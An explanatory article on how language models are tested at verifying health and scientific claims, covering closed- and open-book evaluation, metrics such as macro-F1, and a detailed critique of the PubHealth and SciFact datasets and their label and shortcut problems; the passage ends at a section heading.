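# How well language models verify health and scientific claims

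## Checking a claim against evidence or from memory

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. People ask chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whether a supplement works or a treatment is safe. The answers depend partly on what the models learned from their training text. Researchers measure that knowledge by giving a model single statements about health or science and comparing its judgments with those people made beforehand. The method and most of its vocabulary come from research on automated fact-checking, which began with journalism and politics.

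### Claims, evidence and verdicts

A claim is a single statement that someone could check, such as "rapamycin slows aging in fruit flies". In *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) give two examples of statements that don't qualify. Nobody can gather evidence for "I woke up at 7 am today", and "cubist art is beautiful" is a matter of taste. For science, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, also ask that a claim state one finding about one thing. They would split a sentence about how far virus droplets travel and how long they stay in the air, because one part could be right and the other wrong.

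Evidence is text that bears on the claim, such as a study's abstract or an encyclopedia article. A verdict is the label that a person, a dataset or a model gives the claim. In most datasets, the evidence can support the claim, refute it, or not hold enough information to decide. Vladika and Matthes (2023), in *Scientific Fact-Checking*, found that the meaning of "not enough information" changes from dataset to dataset. In SciFact, a collection of expert-written claims paired with research abstracts, it means that none of the abstracts provided settles the claim. Elsewhere it means that the evidence addresses the claim and reports that the question is still open.

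### Three questions

People who test a model on claims can easily confuse three questions: whether a claim is true, whether a given text supports it, and whether the model knows the answer from memory.

In 2020, Wadden and colleagues ran an early checking system on a claim that lopinavir/ritonavir, a pair of antiviral drugs, helps patients with COVID-19. The system found one abstract reporting that virus levels fell significantly after treatment, and another reporting that the drugs had failed to cure infected patients. The right verdict is "supports" for the first abstract and "refutes" for the second, but neither abstract settles whether the drugs help. Wadden and colleagues write that settling this would require a team of experts to carry out a systematic review, which searches for all the relevant studies and weighs them together.

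Suppose the drugs do not help. A model that reads the first abstract and answers "supports" is right about the text, though the claim is false. Given only the claim, the same model might answer "false" because its training data included reports that the drugs failed. It might answer "true" because the data included mostly early reports that the drugs looked promising, or it might guess.

Testers can misgrade a model if they use labels made for one of these tasks to score the other. If a label records only that one abstract supports a claim, a model answering from memory can contradict the label and still be right about whether the claim is true. Guo and colleagues recommend "supported" and "refuted" over "true" and "false" for a similar reason, which is that most checking systems don't test whether their evidence is reliable.

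### Finding the evidence and judging by it

Automated checking usually has two stages. The first is retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of texts for evidence. Older search methods match the words of the claim with the words of the documents. Newer ones turn both into lists of numbers that lie close together when the meanings are similar, so that a search for "fruit fly" can also find "Drosophila". In the second stage a model reads the claim together with the retrieved text and gives a verdict. (Some systems add a step in between, to pick out the sentences that matter.)

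Mistakes in the search carry over into the verdict. Vladika and Matthes report that when researchers enlarged SciFact's collection from about 5,000 abstracts to 500,000, the quality of the final verdicts fell by at least 15 points. Research has nonetheless focused more on judging claims than on finding the evidence. *Show Me the Work* (2025) cites an analysis of papers that aimed to automate fact-checking, only 31% of which included a method for retrieving evidence.

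To study judgment separately from search, testers can give the model gold evidence, the text that human annotators marked as settling the claim. A model can be tested from memory (closed-book), where it sees only the claim, or with evidence (open-book), where it also sees a text, either gold evidence or search results. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in both settings with the same prompt. On 63 claims from fact-checking websites, it was right 81.0% of the time from memory and 87.3% with gold evidence. On 55 social-media claims about climate science, it was right 69.1% of the time from memory and 70.9% with gold evidence. These gains amount to four claims in the first sample and one in the second, so the model could have given most of its verdicts without reading the evidence. It may have seen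 some of the published fact-checks in training, a problem known as contamination.

Testers can tell a model to ignore what it remembers. The prompt in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) forbids outside knowledge and asks for close attention to numbers and units. But models may not obey. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models for a verdict and the sentences it was based on, then deleted those sentences and asked again, four times in all. A model that judges only by the text should switch to "not enough information" after the first deletion. On SciFact claims, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept 24% of its original accuracy after that deletion, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 52%.

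Deng and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memory than on the evidence, but their SciFact figures support this only weakly. No model kept more than 7% of its accuracy after the fourth deletion, which suggests that many of the verdicts that survived earlier deletions had rested on other sentences in the same abstract. The case for memory is stronger on general claims checked against Wikipedia, at least for some models. GPT-4o mini still kept 22% of its accuracy there after four deletions.

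### How a model comes to hold facts

During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and a procedure adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct word more likely. Completing "Drosophila is a kind of fruit..." is easier if the model has stored the fact that Drosophila is a fly, so training puts facts into the parameters along with grammar, as *PretrainRL* (2026) explains. Facts that appear often in the text leave a stronger trace than rare ones, which are harder to retrieve, according to *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026).

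A model can judge a claim with a weaker memory of the fact than it needs to answer an open question. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models could tell a right answer from a wrong one before they could produce the right one. After further training on a changed answer, they produced the new answer but tended to accept the old one too. Correctly labeling a claim "true" is therefore rather weak evidence that a model knows the fact, unless the same model also rejects a rival claim.

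A model can also store a fact but fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 supplied 95–98% of them when the prompt included the passage leading up to the fact. They failed on 25–33% of the same facts when they were asked about each one in several different ways and could not reason before answering.

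The prompt, which is the text the model receives, affects the result. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the claim, but no examples. A few-shot prompt adds worked examples, typically 10 to 100 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which tested GPT-3. The examples don't change the model's parameters. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as a way to activate knowledge the model already has.

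In step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before its verdict. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that this raised scores on arithmetic and other reasoning problems. It also helps with plain recall. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that models held but could not produce directly. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) traces part of such gains to related facts that the model writes down first, and finds that the final answer is worse when the model invents those facts.

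Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of the task, which changes its parameters. A fine-tuned model's score therefore reflects both what it learned in earlier training and what it learned from the dataset's labels.

### Scores and baselines

Accuracy is the share of claims on which the model's verdict matches the dataset's label. The majority baseline is the accuracy a model would get by always giving the most common label. In a dataset of 70 true claims and 30 false ones, that baseline is 70%, so a model with 70% accuracy does no better than one that labels every claim true.

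Macro-F1 gives a low score to a model that labels every claim "true". For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that were right, and recall is the share of claims with that label that the model found. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). On "true", the model has a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.82. It never says "false", so its F1 on that label is 0. Macro-F1 is the average over the labels, here 0.41.

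| Who answers | Accuracy | F1 on "true" | F1 on "false" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that always says "true" | 70% | 0.82 | 0 | 0.41 |
| A coin, on average | 50% | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| A model that gets 50 of the 70 true claims and 20 of the 30 false ones right | 70% | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The coin does worse than the first model on accuracy and better on macro-F1.

The example is close to a real case. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) tested how well models check climate claims from memory. Llama 3.1 8B reached an accuracy of 72%. The results for each label imply that roughly seven in ten of the claims had the same label, so giving that label every time would have been about as accurate. However, the model's macro-F1 was 0.71, far higher than that strategy could achieve. Qwen3 32B, a model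 from 2025, reached an accuracy of 82% and a macro-F1 of 0.77.

Neither measure helps when the wording of a claim reveals its label. If a dataset's false claims were made by inserting "not", a program can score well by looking for "not", without any medical knowledge. To check for this, researchers train a claim-only baseline, a classifier (often a very simple one) that learns from claims and labels without any evidence, and test how well it predicts the labels of new claims. Usmanova and colleagues found that a classifier that looked only at which words a claim contained beat random guessing by 6.5 points of macro-F1 on SciFact and by 26.7 points on ClimateCheck, the dataset of social-media claims about climate.

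On ClimateCheck, the word-counting classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.59, and Claude Opus 4.8, working from memory on its 55 claims, had 0.60. The classifier had trained on about 2,500 labeled claims from the same dataset and Opus answered without such training, so the similar scores don't imply that Opus also relied on word counts. But macro-F1 alone can't show which of the two had any knowledge of climate science.

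### What is different about health and science

Scientific claims need annotators who know the field, as Wadden and colleagues point out, whereas crowd workers can check many political claims. That makes scientific labels expensive and datasets small. Labels can also go out of date when new research supports a claim that older research refuted, and studies of the same question sometimes disagree. Medicine handles this with systematic reviews that grade the strength of the evidence. Vladika and Matthes found in 2023 that none of the scientific datasets they surveyed accounted for changing evidence, disagreement between studies or differences in the strength of evidence. A model that contradicts a label may therefore be wrong, or it may have been trained on later studies than the annotators read.

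The texts are also difficult to interpret. In one example from Wadden and colleagues, the claim is about heart injury and the evidence is a study that reports higher levels of troponin. The model needs to know that troponin is a heart muscle protein and that raised levels are a sign of injury, which neither the claim nor the evidence states. It also has to follow which way a measurement moves, because replacing "higher" with "lower" would turn support into refutation. Finally, it has to recognize that the study's "p < 0.001" indicates a statistically significant difference.

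## PubHealth and the verdicts of fact-checkers

Fact-checking websites publish verdicts on whether claims are true, and they can use any evidence to reach them. Researchers reuse these verdicts as labels for testing models. PubHealth, a widely used dataset of this kind, holds 11,832 claims. Kotonya and Toni (2020) introduced it in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*. They wanted claims that take expertise to check, because most earlier datasets dealt with politics. Each claim comes with a news or fact-checking article and a short explanation from the same web page.

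### How Kotonya and Toni built it

PubHealth began with 39,301 scraped claims. Of these, 27,578 came from five fact-checking sites: Snopes, PolitiFact, Truth or Fiction, FactCheck and Full Fact. Another 9,023 were headlines from the health pages of two news agencies, the Associated Press (AP) and Reuters. The remaining 2,700 came from HealthNewsReview, a site that reviewed how well news stories and press releases covered health research.

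Most of the fact-checks were about politics or the economy, so Kotonya and Toni filtered them for health content. They gathered about 7,000 health terms from medical websites, added 65 by hand, and kept an entry if its claim or its article contained more than three different terms. They based that threshold on the Reuters health stories, all of which they wanted to keep. They also removed claims under 25 or over 400 characters.

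The filter let in some entries that have little to do with health. *Enhancing Health Fact-Checking with LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) prints two of them, one about a hoax that the basketball player Michael Jordan had died and one about a photograph of a mysterious animal's feet. They probably passed because the first article mentions a heart attack and paramedics, and the second describes mange, a skin disease in dogs.

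The websites had used 141 labels, which Kotonya and Toni reduced to four. "Pants on fire" and "mostly false" became "false". "Half true", "misleading" and "outdated" became "mixture", and "no evidence" became "unproven". Some of the original labels did not concern the truth of the statement. "Misattributed", for instance, became "false", so sound medical advice credited to the wrong doctor could count as a false claim.

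The news headlines had no labels. Kotonya and Toni assumed they were all true because they came from reputable agencies, and excluded only a few types of entry, such as interviews and corrections. The table gives their counts by source, with recalculated column totals.

| Source | True | False | Mixture | Unproven | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | 2,132 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,132 |
| Reuters | 1,971 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,971 |
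| HealthNewsReview | 819 | 839 | 745 | 0 | 2,403 |
| PolitiFact | 671 | 1,339 | 423 | 0 | 2,433 |
| Snopes | 386 | 1,131 | 405 | 220 | 2,142 |
| Truth or Fiction | 132 | 172 | 120 | 72 | 496 |
| Full Fact | 65 | 39 | 16 | 48 | 168 |
| FactCheck | 0 | 50 | 29 | 8 | 87 |
| **Sum of the column** | **6,176** | **3,570** | **1,738** | **348** | **11,832** |
| Total as printed in 2020 | 6,176 | 3,570 | 1,526 | 299 | 11,832 |

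The printed totals for "mixture" and "unproven" are too low. With the corrected totals, the four labels add up to 11,832. "True" is the largest class, with 52% of the claims against 30% for "false", although Kotonya and Toni write that most of the claims are false. Their description does fit the claims from the five fact-checking sites, 51% of which are false. Zhang and colleagues later make the same mistake when they describe PubHealth as biased toward false statements, though true claims outnumber false ones by more than two to one in their own training data.

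### What it takes to settle a claim

Medical knowledge is enough to judge some PubHealth claims. One claim labeled "false" is that salt lamps reduce anxiety and improve sleep by giving off negatively charged ions. Someone who knows the research on such ions could reject it without knowing who made it.

Another claim labeled "false" is that children who watch at least 30 minutes of the cartoon "Peppa Pig" a day are 56% more likely to develop autism. A doctor would doubt this too, but the journalist judged it false because the Harvard study behind it does not exist, and neither does the scientist who supposedly published it. Settling the claim requires knowing where it came from.

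Fact-checkers often refute a claim by examining its source rather than by finding evidence that contradicts it. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) examines how PolitiFact and Snopes refuted 75 false or mostly false claims on all kinds of subjects. In 49 cases (65%), the refutation depended on knowing the claim's source. The fact-checkers showed, for example, that the source was satire or that it didn't support the claim. They found evidence that directly contradicted the claim in only 20 cases. One of the false claims was that producing COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. Nobody had reason to deny this before the fact-check, so a search for contrary evidence would have found nothing. A model that rejects such a claim from memory may have been trained on the fact-check, or it may be rejecting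 the claim only because it sounds implausible.

The headline "Families tell U.S. lawmakers of heparin deaths" has the label "true". Heparin is a blood thinner, and the story was about a man who said that a contaminated batch had killed his wife and son. The headline reports only that people testified, so it would be true even if they had been wrong about the cause of the deaths. Judging it requires knowing whether the testimony took place, and knowledge of what heparin does is neither necessary nor sufficient.

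Checking the claim "Expired boxes of cake and pancake mix are dangerously toxic" requires medical knowledge. Mold in a mix can cause life-threatening allergic reactions, but being past its date does not in itself make a mix dangerous to ordinarily healthy people. PubHealth's label for the claim is "mixture". A model could get both facts right and still reasonably answer "false", since the claim is about expired mix in general. It would then be marked wrong because it interpreted "dangerously toxic" differently from the journalist.

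Another difficulty is that a fifth of all PubHealth claims, and 43% of those labeled "mixture", come from HealthNewsReview, whose reviewers gave stars for the quality of the reporting. Kotonya and Toni turned zero to two stars into "false", three into "mixture" and four or five into "true", so a careless story about a real finding can count as a false claim. PubHealth labels "FDA allows marketing of cooling cap to reduce hair loss during chemotherapy" a "mixture", although whether the US drug regulator allowed this is a yes-or-no question. The label makes sense if it records a three-star review. In *pubhealth converted*, a copy of the dataset on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, the claim that some cases of appendicitis may not need emergency surgery is labeled "true", but its explanation begins with a complaint that few news organizations covered the story.

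Researchers who want to test medical knowledge can select suitable claims, as Kaur, Choudhury and Pruthi (2023) did for *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions*. They dropped claims that were about politics or general news, mentioned people or numbers, or were true only at a certain time, such as "Measles outbreak kills more than 4,000 in Congo this year". They kept 1,779 claims from PubHealth and a second collection of 3,500 medical claims. Even if all 1,779 came from PubHealth, they would be only 15% of it. False claims outnumber true ones in their selection, 854 to 766, probably because they removed so many headlines.

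### How the source can reveal the label

The 4,103 agency headlines are all labeled "true" and make up 66% of that class. They also have a recognizable style. A headline like "Britain to reveal trial criteria for coronavirus antibody tests" is easy to tell apart from a Facebook rumor. A system could learn to label anything that sounds like a news agency "true" and often be right without using any knowledge of health.

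By the table's counts, a program that recognized every agency headline, labeled those "true" and labeled everything else "false" would match 7,673 of the 11,832 labels. That is an accuracy of 65%, against 52% for always answering "true". In studies that keep only the true and false claims, the figures would be 79% and 63%. A real program would not recognize every headline, but it might pick up other clues.

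A claim-only baseline would measure the problem directly. *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking* (2022) includes one for SciFact, and it scored well above the majority baseline. No one appears to have published a claim-only baseline for PubHealth, so the evidence there is indirect.

In *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification*, Pan, Zhang and Kan (2023) tested whether fact-checking models carry over to new datasets. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on one dataset at a time, using three labels. On PubHealth claims, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.72 when trained on other claims from PubHealth, but at most 0.22 when trained on any other dataset. The gap could mean that the PubHealth-trained model had learned clues peculiar to that dataset. But 0.22 is suspiciously low, because answering "supports" every time would give about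 0.25. The models trained on other datasets probably overused "not enough information", which was the right label for only 4% of the PubHealth claims. When Pan and colleagues removed that label, the best of these models had an F1 of 0.60.

The results of Zhang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a classifier on true and false claims with their articles, also hint at this shortcut. A program that accepted only agency headlines would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.66 on "true". After training on 1,000 claims, the fine-tuned classifier had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.67. Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether those figures are for "true". If they are, they closely match the shortcut's, though this could be a coincidence.

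In 2020, Kotonya and Toni gave a classifier the claim with randomly selected sentences from its article, and it was right only 21% of the time. It would have scored more than twice that by always answering "true", so something had probably gone wrong in its training. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that a claim's style reveals much about its verdict.

Kotonya and Toni had practical reasons for using headlines. Health stories are easy to find on news sites, which put them in their own section, while fact-checking sites mostly cover politics. Another reason, which they don't give, is that fact-checkers rarely publish verdicts on true claims. Glockner and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the claims PolitiFact checked in 2021 were correct. Without another source of true claims, a health dataset would contain mostly false ones, and a model could score well by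 always answering "false". It would have been safer to take true and false claims from the same kinds of sources.

A chatbot that has never trained on PubHealth's labels can't have learned this shortcut from them, but it may still be more likely to rate a sentence as true if it sounds like the news.

### Verdicts with the article at hand

In the original experiments, a program ranked the sentences of each article by their similarity to the claim, and a classifier took the claim and the top five sentences as input. The best classifier was SciBERT, a small language model trained on scientific papers, with an accuracy of 69.7% and a macro-F1 of 0.705. BERT, a similar model trained on general text, scored 66.0% and 0.639. Kotonya and Toni take this as evidence that training on text from the field helps.

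SciBERT's accuracy is only about five points higher than that of the imaginary program that recognizes headlines. But that program never outputs "mixture" or "unproven", so its macro-F1 would be 0.36. SciBERT's is far higher, which means it must have used something besides the style of the headlines.

A model given the fact-checking article may have used the verdict itself, because such articles usually state their conclusion. Glockner and colleagues call this leaked evidence. They tested its effect on a different dataset, which pairs claims with search results. A BERT classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.60 on PolitiFact claims whose search results contained leaked evidence, and 0.26 on the others. A high score on PubHealth with the article therefore shows that a model can find and understand a conclusion a journalist has already written, which requires little medical knowledge.

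Glockner and colleagues also considered a stricter test, in which a model sees only the documents that the fact-checker cited. They judged these documents, which don't contain the verdict, insufficient for reaching it, because the documents often become relevant to the claim only once someone explains the connection.

### Explanations by journalists and by models

Kotonya and Toni believed that PubHealth was the first fact-checking dataset to include texts that journalists wrote specifically to explain verdicts. Researchers can use these texts to study whether a model gives good reasons for its answer, but the texts vary a lot by source. A Snopes explanation may list what is true and what is false in a claim, while an AP or Reuters explanation is the opening paragraph of the story. So more than a third of the explanations in PubHealth repeat the headline at greater length and give no reason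 to believe it.

In *Tell Me Why*, Zarharan, Wullschleger and colleagues (2024) asked larger language models for both verdicts and explanations. They used a later version of PubHealth, with 12,243 claims and all four labels, and had GPT-3.5 summarize each article. The models then judged each claim using the summary of its article. Many summaries must have made this easy. For example, the first sentence of one summary states that the claim, that President Obama's administration had shut down the Amber Alert system for missing children, is false.

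Without examples, GPT-4 had a macro-F1 of only 0.53. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, had 0.21 without examples and 0.72 after fine-tuning on PubHealth. Fine-tuning on so few examples can't have taught Mistral much medicine, so most of the gain probably came from learning how PubHealth uses its labels. GPT-4's F1 rose to 0.70 when Zarharan and colleagues weighted each label by its frequency, which suggests it had the most trouble with the two rare labels, "mixture" and "unproven", whose boundaries are also the hardest to guess.

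Five annotators spent about 250 hours judging explanations for 52 claims. They used seven criteria, such as whether an explanation contradicted the summary, left out something important or added information from elsewhere. In the best settings, 48% of the models' explanations met all seven criteria, compared with only 19% of the journalists' explanations.

Zarharan and colleagues suggest that human explanations "are not always of good quality", but the comparison with the models puts the journalists at a disadvantage. Half of the journalists' explanations failed the criterion against extra information because they drew on sources or knowledge beyond the article, as a fact-checker should. The models were told to use only the summary and received credit under the criteria for doing so.

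The models explained verdicts better when they also had to reach them. When they were given the correct verdict and asked to justify it, they tended to summarize the whole article, and their explanations averaged 123 words. When they gave a verdict and an explanation together, the explanations averaged 94 words, and annotators rated them higher on nearly every criterion.

### Newer models

*GraphCheck* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested several models from late 2024 on 1,231 PubHealth claims, each paired with a text about a tenth as long as the usual article. The models had to say whether the text supported the claim. Chen and colleagues appear to have merged "false", "mixture" and "unproven" into one label, since 51.3% of the claims are unsupported. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of correct answers on each label, so guessing gives 50%. OpenAI's o1 scored 74.8%,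 Claude 3.5 Sonnet 73.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B, a smaller open model, 76.9%. The same three models scored between 85% and 91% on SciFact.

PubHealth's labels may explain part of that gap. If a label records a reviewer's star rating of a news story, or an editor's choice between "mostly true" and "half true", a model won't reliably predict it even by reading carefully. This would also explain why o1 did no better than a smaller model.

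*How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (Garg and Fetzer, 2025) tested how well seven models judge claims from memory, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemma 3, both released in 2025. The study kept 9,088 PubHealth claims labelled "true" or "false". The best models were wrong on about 28% of the claims, and the weakest, Microsoft's Phi-4, on about 44%. Always answering "true" would be wrong on roughly 37%, based on the proportions in the full dataset. GPT-4.1 did best in the study's statistical comparison. Garg and Fetzer left out reasoning models such as o3 and GPT-5 because of the cost.

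Garg and Fetzer also report that models did better on claims from Fox News and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) than on claims from the journal publisher Nature. They suggest this is because news is more common in training data and scientific abstracts combine several cautious findings. But PubHealth took no claims from these three sources. Garg and Fetzer identified the sources from web addresses, probably of pages that the articles linked to. Articles that link to a scientific journal may often be HealthNewsReview's. If so, the models were failing to predict star ratings.

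The studies differ too much for a ranking of their scores:

| Study | Labels | What the model saw | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotonya and Toni | 4 | Claim and five sentences of the article | SciBERT, fine-tuned: macro-F1 0.705 |
| Pan and colleagues | 3 | Claim and the journalist's explanation | RoBERTa, fine-tuned: macro-F1 0.72 |
| Zarharan and colleagues | 4 | Claim and a summary of the article | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned: macro-F1 0.72 |
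| Zhang and colleagues | 2 (true, false) | Claim and article | SciBERT, fine-tuned: F1 0.83 |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 (true, all others) | Claim and a short text | Llama 3.3 70B: balanced accuracy 76.9% |
| Garg and Fetzer | 2 (true, false) | Claim only | GPT-4.1: accuracy about 72% |

Dropping the claims labeled "mixture" or "unproven" makes the task easier, because these are the claims careful people are most likely to disagree on. It also raises the share of agency headlines from 35% to 42%.

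There appear to be no published results for the leading models of 2026 when given PubHealth claims with their articles. Researchers still use the claims for other purposes, such as testing retrieval systems, and the Pinocchio test includes some that models must judge from memory. Two other tests have similar names. PubHealthTab, one of the datasets in *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026), pairs health claims with tables, and PubHealthBench, from *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), covers official UK health guidance.

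## SciFact and what it means for a study to support a claim

PubHealth's labels record whether a journalist judged a claim to be true. Each label in SciFact, the dataset that Wadden and colleagues released in 2020, instead records how a single claim relates to a single research abstract.

Most earlier datasets gave each claim a single label for its truth. This works for "Barack Obama was the 44th President of the United States", which anyone can check on Wikipedia. Labeling a scientific claim this way would require a systematic review, which can take many months, and SciFact has 1,409 claims. Wadden and colleagues therefore chose the simpler task of comparing a claim with one abstract at a time.

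Every "supports" or "refutes" label in SciFact comes with at least one rationale, a minimal set of sentences that an expert could reasonably take to imply the verdict. A rationale doesn't have to prove the verdict. For example, one abstract reports that feeding rapamycin to adult Drosophila lengthens their lives, and this is labeled as support for the claim that rapamycin slows aging in fruit flies. But a drug could lengthen life by preventing one common cause of death, without slowing aging.

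### From citations to claims

Wadden and colleagues started with articles cited at least ten times and published in well-regarded journals, such as *Cell*, *Nature* and the *BMJ*. They then collected sentences from other papers that cited these articles. Such a sentence usually states what the cited study found, so it provides a claim and points to the evidence.

Annotators, mostly life science students, read sentences that cited a study and wrote up to three claims from each, without seeing the study's abstract. One sentence called for more research on a signaling pathway in fat tissue and mentioned in passing that another pathway, IL-6, matters in heart disease. The annotator wrote a claim from only the second point: "IL-6 signaling plays a major role in atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease."

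Researchers mostly cite studies that support their statements, so this method produces few claims that the cited abstract refutes. To get more, an expert in language processing wrote negated versions of existing claims. Most of these reverse the direction of an effect. For example, "A high microerythrocyte count protects against severe anemia" became a claim that a high count raises vulnerability to it. The expert skipped claims that could be negated only by adding an obvious word like "not".

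Other annotators then compared each claim with the abstracts that the original sentence cited. They found evidence in 63% of these abstracts. The final labels were "supports" for 556 claims, "refutes" for 337 and "not enough information" for 516.

Wadden and colleagues added abstracts to make the search harder, bringing the whole collection to 5,183. For each citing sentence, they took five papers that the same article cited in a different paragraph. These papers tend to be on similar topics but probably don't contain evidence for the claim, since the article cited them elsewhere and not for that claim.

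To measure how consistent the labels are, a second annotator labeled 232 of the pairs independently. The result was a Cohen's kappa of 0.75. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. If the pairs they both labeled had the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, chance agreement would be about 35%, and a kappa of 0.75 would mean that the annotators agreed on about 84% of pairs. Even a careful reader therefore shouldn't expect to match every label.

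### The first system and its mistakes

Wadden and colleagues built VeriSci, a system that works in three steps. It first finds the three abstracts whose words best match the claim. It then selects sentences from those abstracts that look like a rationale, and finally assigns a label based on those sentences and the claim. The last two steps use versions of RoBERTa, the small language model that Pan and colleagues later tested on PubHealth.

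SciFact's main score is an F1 over abstracts rather than an average over labels. An abstract counts as correct if it is evidence for or against the claim, the model labels it correctly, and the sentences the model selects include a full rationale. VeriSci scored 72.7 when given the right abstract and 46.5 when it had to find the abstract itself.

When VeriSci received the right abstract, 85% of its verdicts were correct, but it missed more than a third of the evidence. When it had to search, more than half of the abstracts it returned were wrong. The first setting was also easier because every abstract supported or refuted its claim, so the score of 72.7 doesn't measure whether VeriSci would accept an abstract that does neither.

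VeriSci benefited from training on claims from outside science. Its third step was 75.7% accurate when trained on SciFact alone, and 81.9% accurate when trained first on FEVER, a large set of claims about Wikipedia articles. The extra training corrected 44 verdicts, 36 of which had been "not enough information". Wadden and colleagues think the model had learned to recognize general phrases such as "is associated with".

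Wadden and colleagues also trained a claim-only baseline, which was right 44.5% of the time on the development set, the part of the dataset set aside for tuning. Always guessing "supports", the largest class, would be right for 41.3% of the 300 claims there. A gap this small could be chance, and they took it as some reassurance that the negated claims contain no obvious clues. Later claim-only baselines, including Usmanova and colleagues' word-counting classifier, did find clues in SciFact.

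A model that saw the evidence but not the claim was right 53.3% of the time. Nobody can tell whether a text supports a claim they haven't seen, so the model must have used some other clue, possibly missing text. *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026) points out that SciFact marks no evidence sentences for claims labeled "not enough information". If researchers use the marked sentences as input, the evidence field for these claims is always empty, and a model can label them correctly without reading anything. Wadden and colleagues partly avoided this by filling the field with the most similar sentence from the abstract, but in training they did so only about half the time.

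They then looked at cases where VeriSci had the right abstract and still failed, and identified five abilities that it lacked:

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Science background | Knowing that Drosophila is a fruit fly |
| Directionality | Seeing that an increase in fat production refutes a claim that it is impaired |
| Numerical reasoning | Reading a hazard ratio of 9.29 for recovery from diabetes as an improvement |
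| Cause and effect | Inferring that a protein helps tumors grow if removing it slows them |
| Coreference | Working out that "the intervention group" means infants on a diet low in saturated fat |

Wadden and colleagues do not report how many errors were of each type, so their analysis can't show whether missing knowledge caused more errors than, for example, trouble with numbers. Verifying many claims also requires several abilities at once.

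The labels of these examples are open to question. In the directionality example, the claim is about the enzyme glucose-6-phosphate dehydrogenase, but the evidence is about "6PGD", the usual abbreviation for 6-phosphogluconate dehydrogenase, a different enzyme in the same pathway. A model that distinguished the two enzymes might reasonably answer "not enough information" and be marked wrong.

### Searching half a million abstracts

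No SciFact claim has one abstract that supports it and another that refutes it, probably because the dataset pairs most claims with only one cited abstract. When Wadden and colleagues ran VeriSci on 36 claims about COVID-19, it found both supporting and refuting evidence for some, including the one about lopinavir/ritonavir. A medical student judged the system's output plausible for 23 of the 36.

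*SciFact-Open* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) took 279 claims from SciFact's test set and enlarged the collection to 500,000 abstracts from medicine and biology, dropping the requirement that articles come from leading journals.

Nobody could read half a million abstracts for each claim, so the pairs to annotate were chosen by pooling, a method from research on search engines. Four existing systems searched the collection, and annotators read the 250 claim–abstract pairs with the highest confidence scores from each system. Removing duplicates left 732 pairs, 251 of which contained evidence. The 209 evidence pairs already known from SciFact brought the total to 460. Every pair that nobody had read counted as "not enough information".

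The systems' F1 scores fell by 15 to 30 points, for different reasons:

| System | F1 on SciFact | F1 on SciFact-Open | Precision on SciFact-Open | Recall on SciFact-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerT5erini | 68.2 | 36.4 | 25.0 | 67.2 |
| ParagraphJoint | 69.1 | 50.3 | 54.7 | 46.5 |
| MultiVerS | 72.5 | 52.4 | 73.6 | 40.7 |

VerT5erini found two thirds of the evidence, but three quarters of what it returned was not evidence. MultiVerS was usually right when it returned an abstract, but it missed most of the evidence. Wadden and colleagues attribute this difference to training, since MultiVerS was trained on 20 irrelevant abstracts for every relevant one and VerT5erini was trained on no irrelevant abstracts.

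The systems rarely confused "supports" with "refutes". They mostly mistook irrelevant abstracts for evidence or overlooked relevant ones, so the larger collection mainly made it harder to tell whether a study bears on a claim. Some of the apparent errors may be valid evidence that no annotator read. When Wadden and colleagues left out the evidence that only one system had contributed to the pool, that system's F1 usually fell by about 15% of its value. A newer system that finds evidence outside the pool would lose points in the same way.

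In the larger collection, 16 of the 81 claims with at least two relevant abstracts had both supporting and contradicting ones. Often the studies had looked at different cases and did not truly conflict.

### When a study covers only part of a claim

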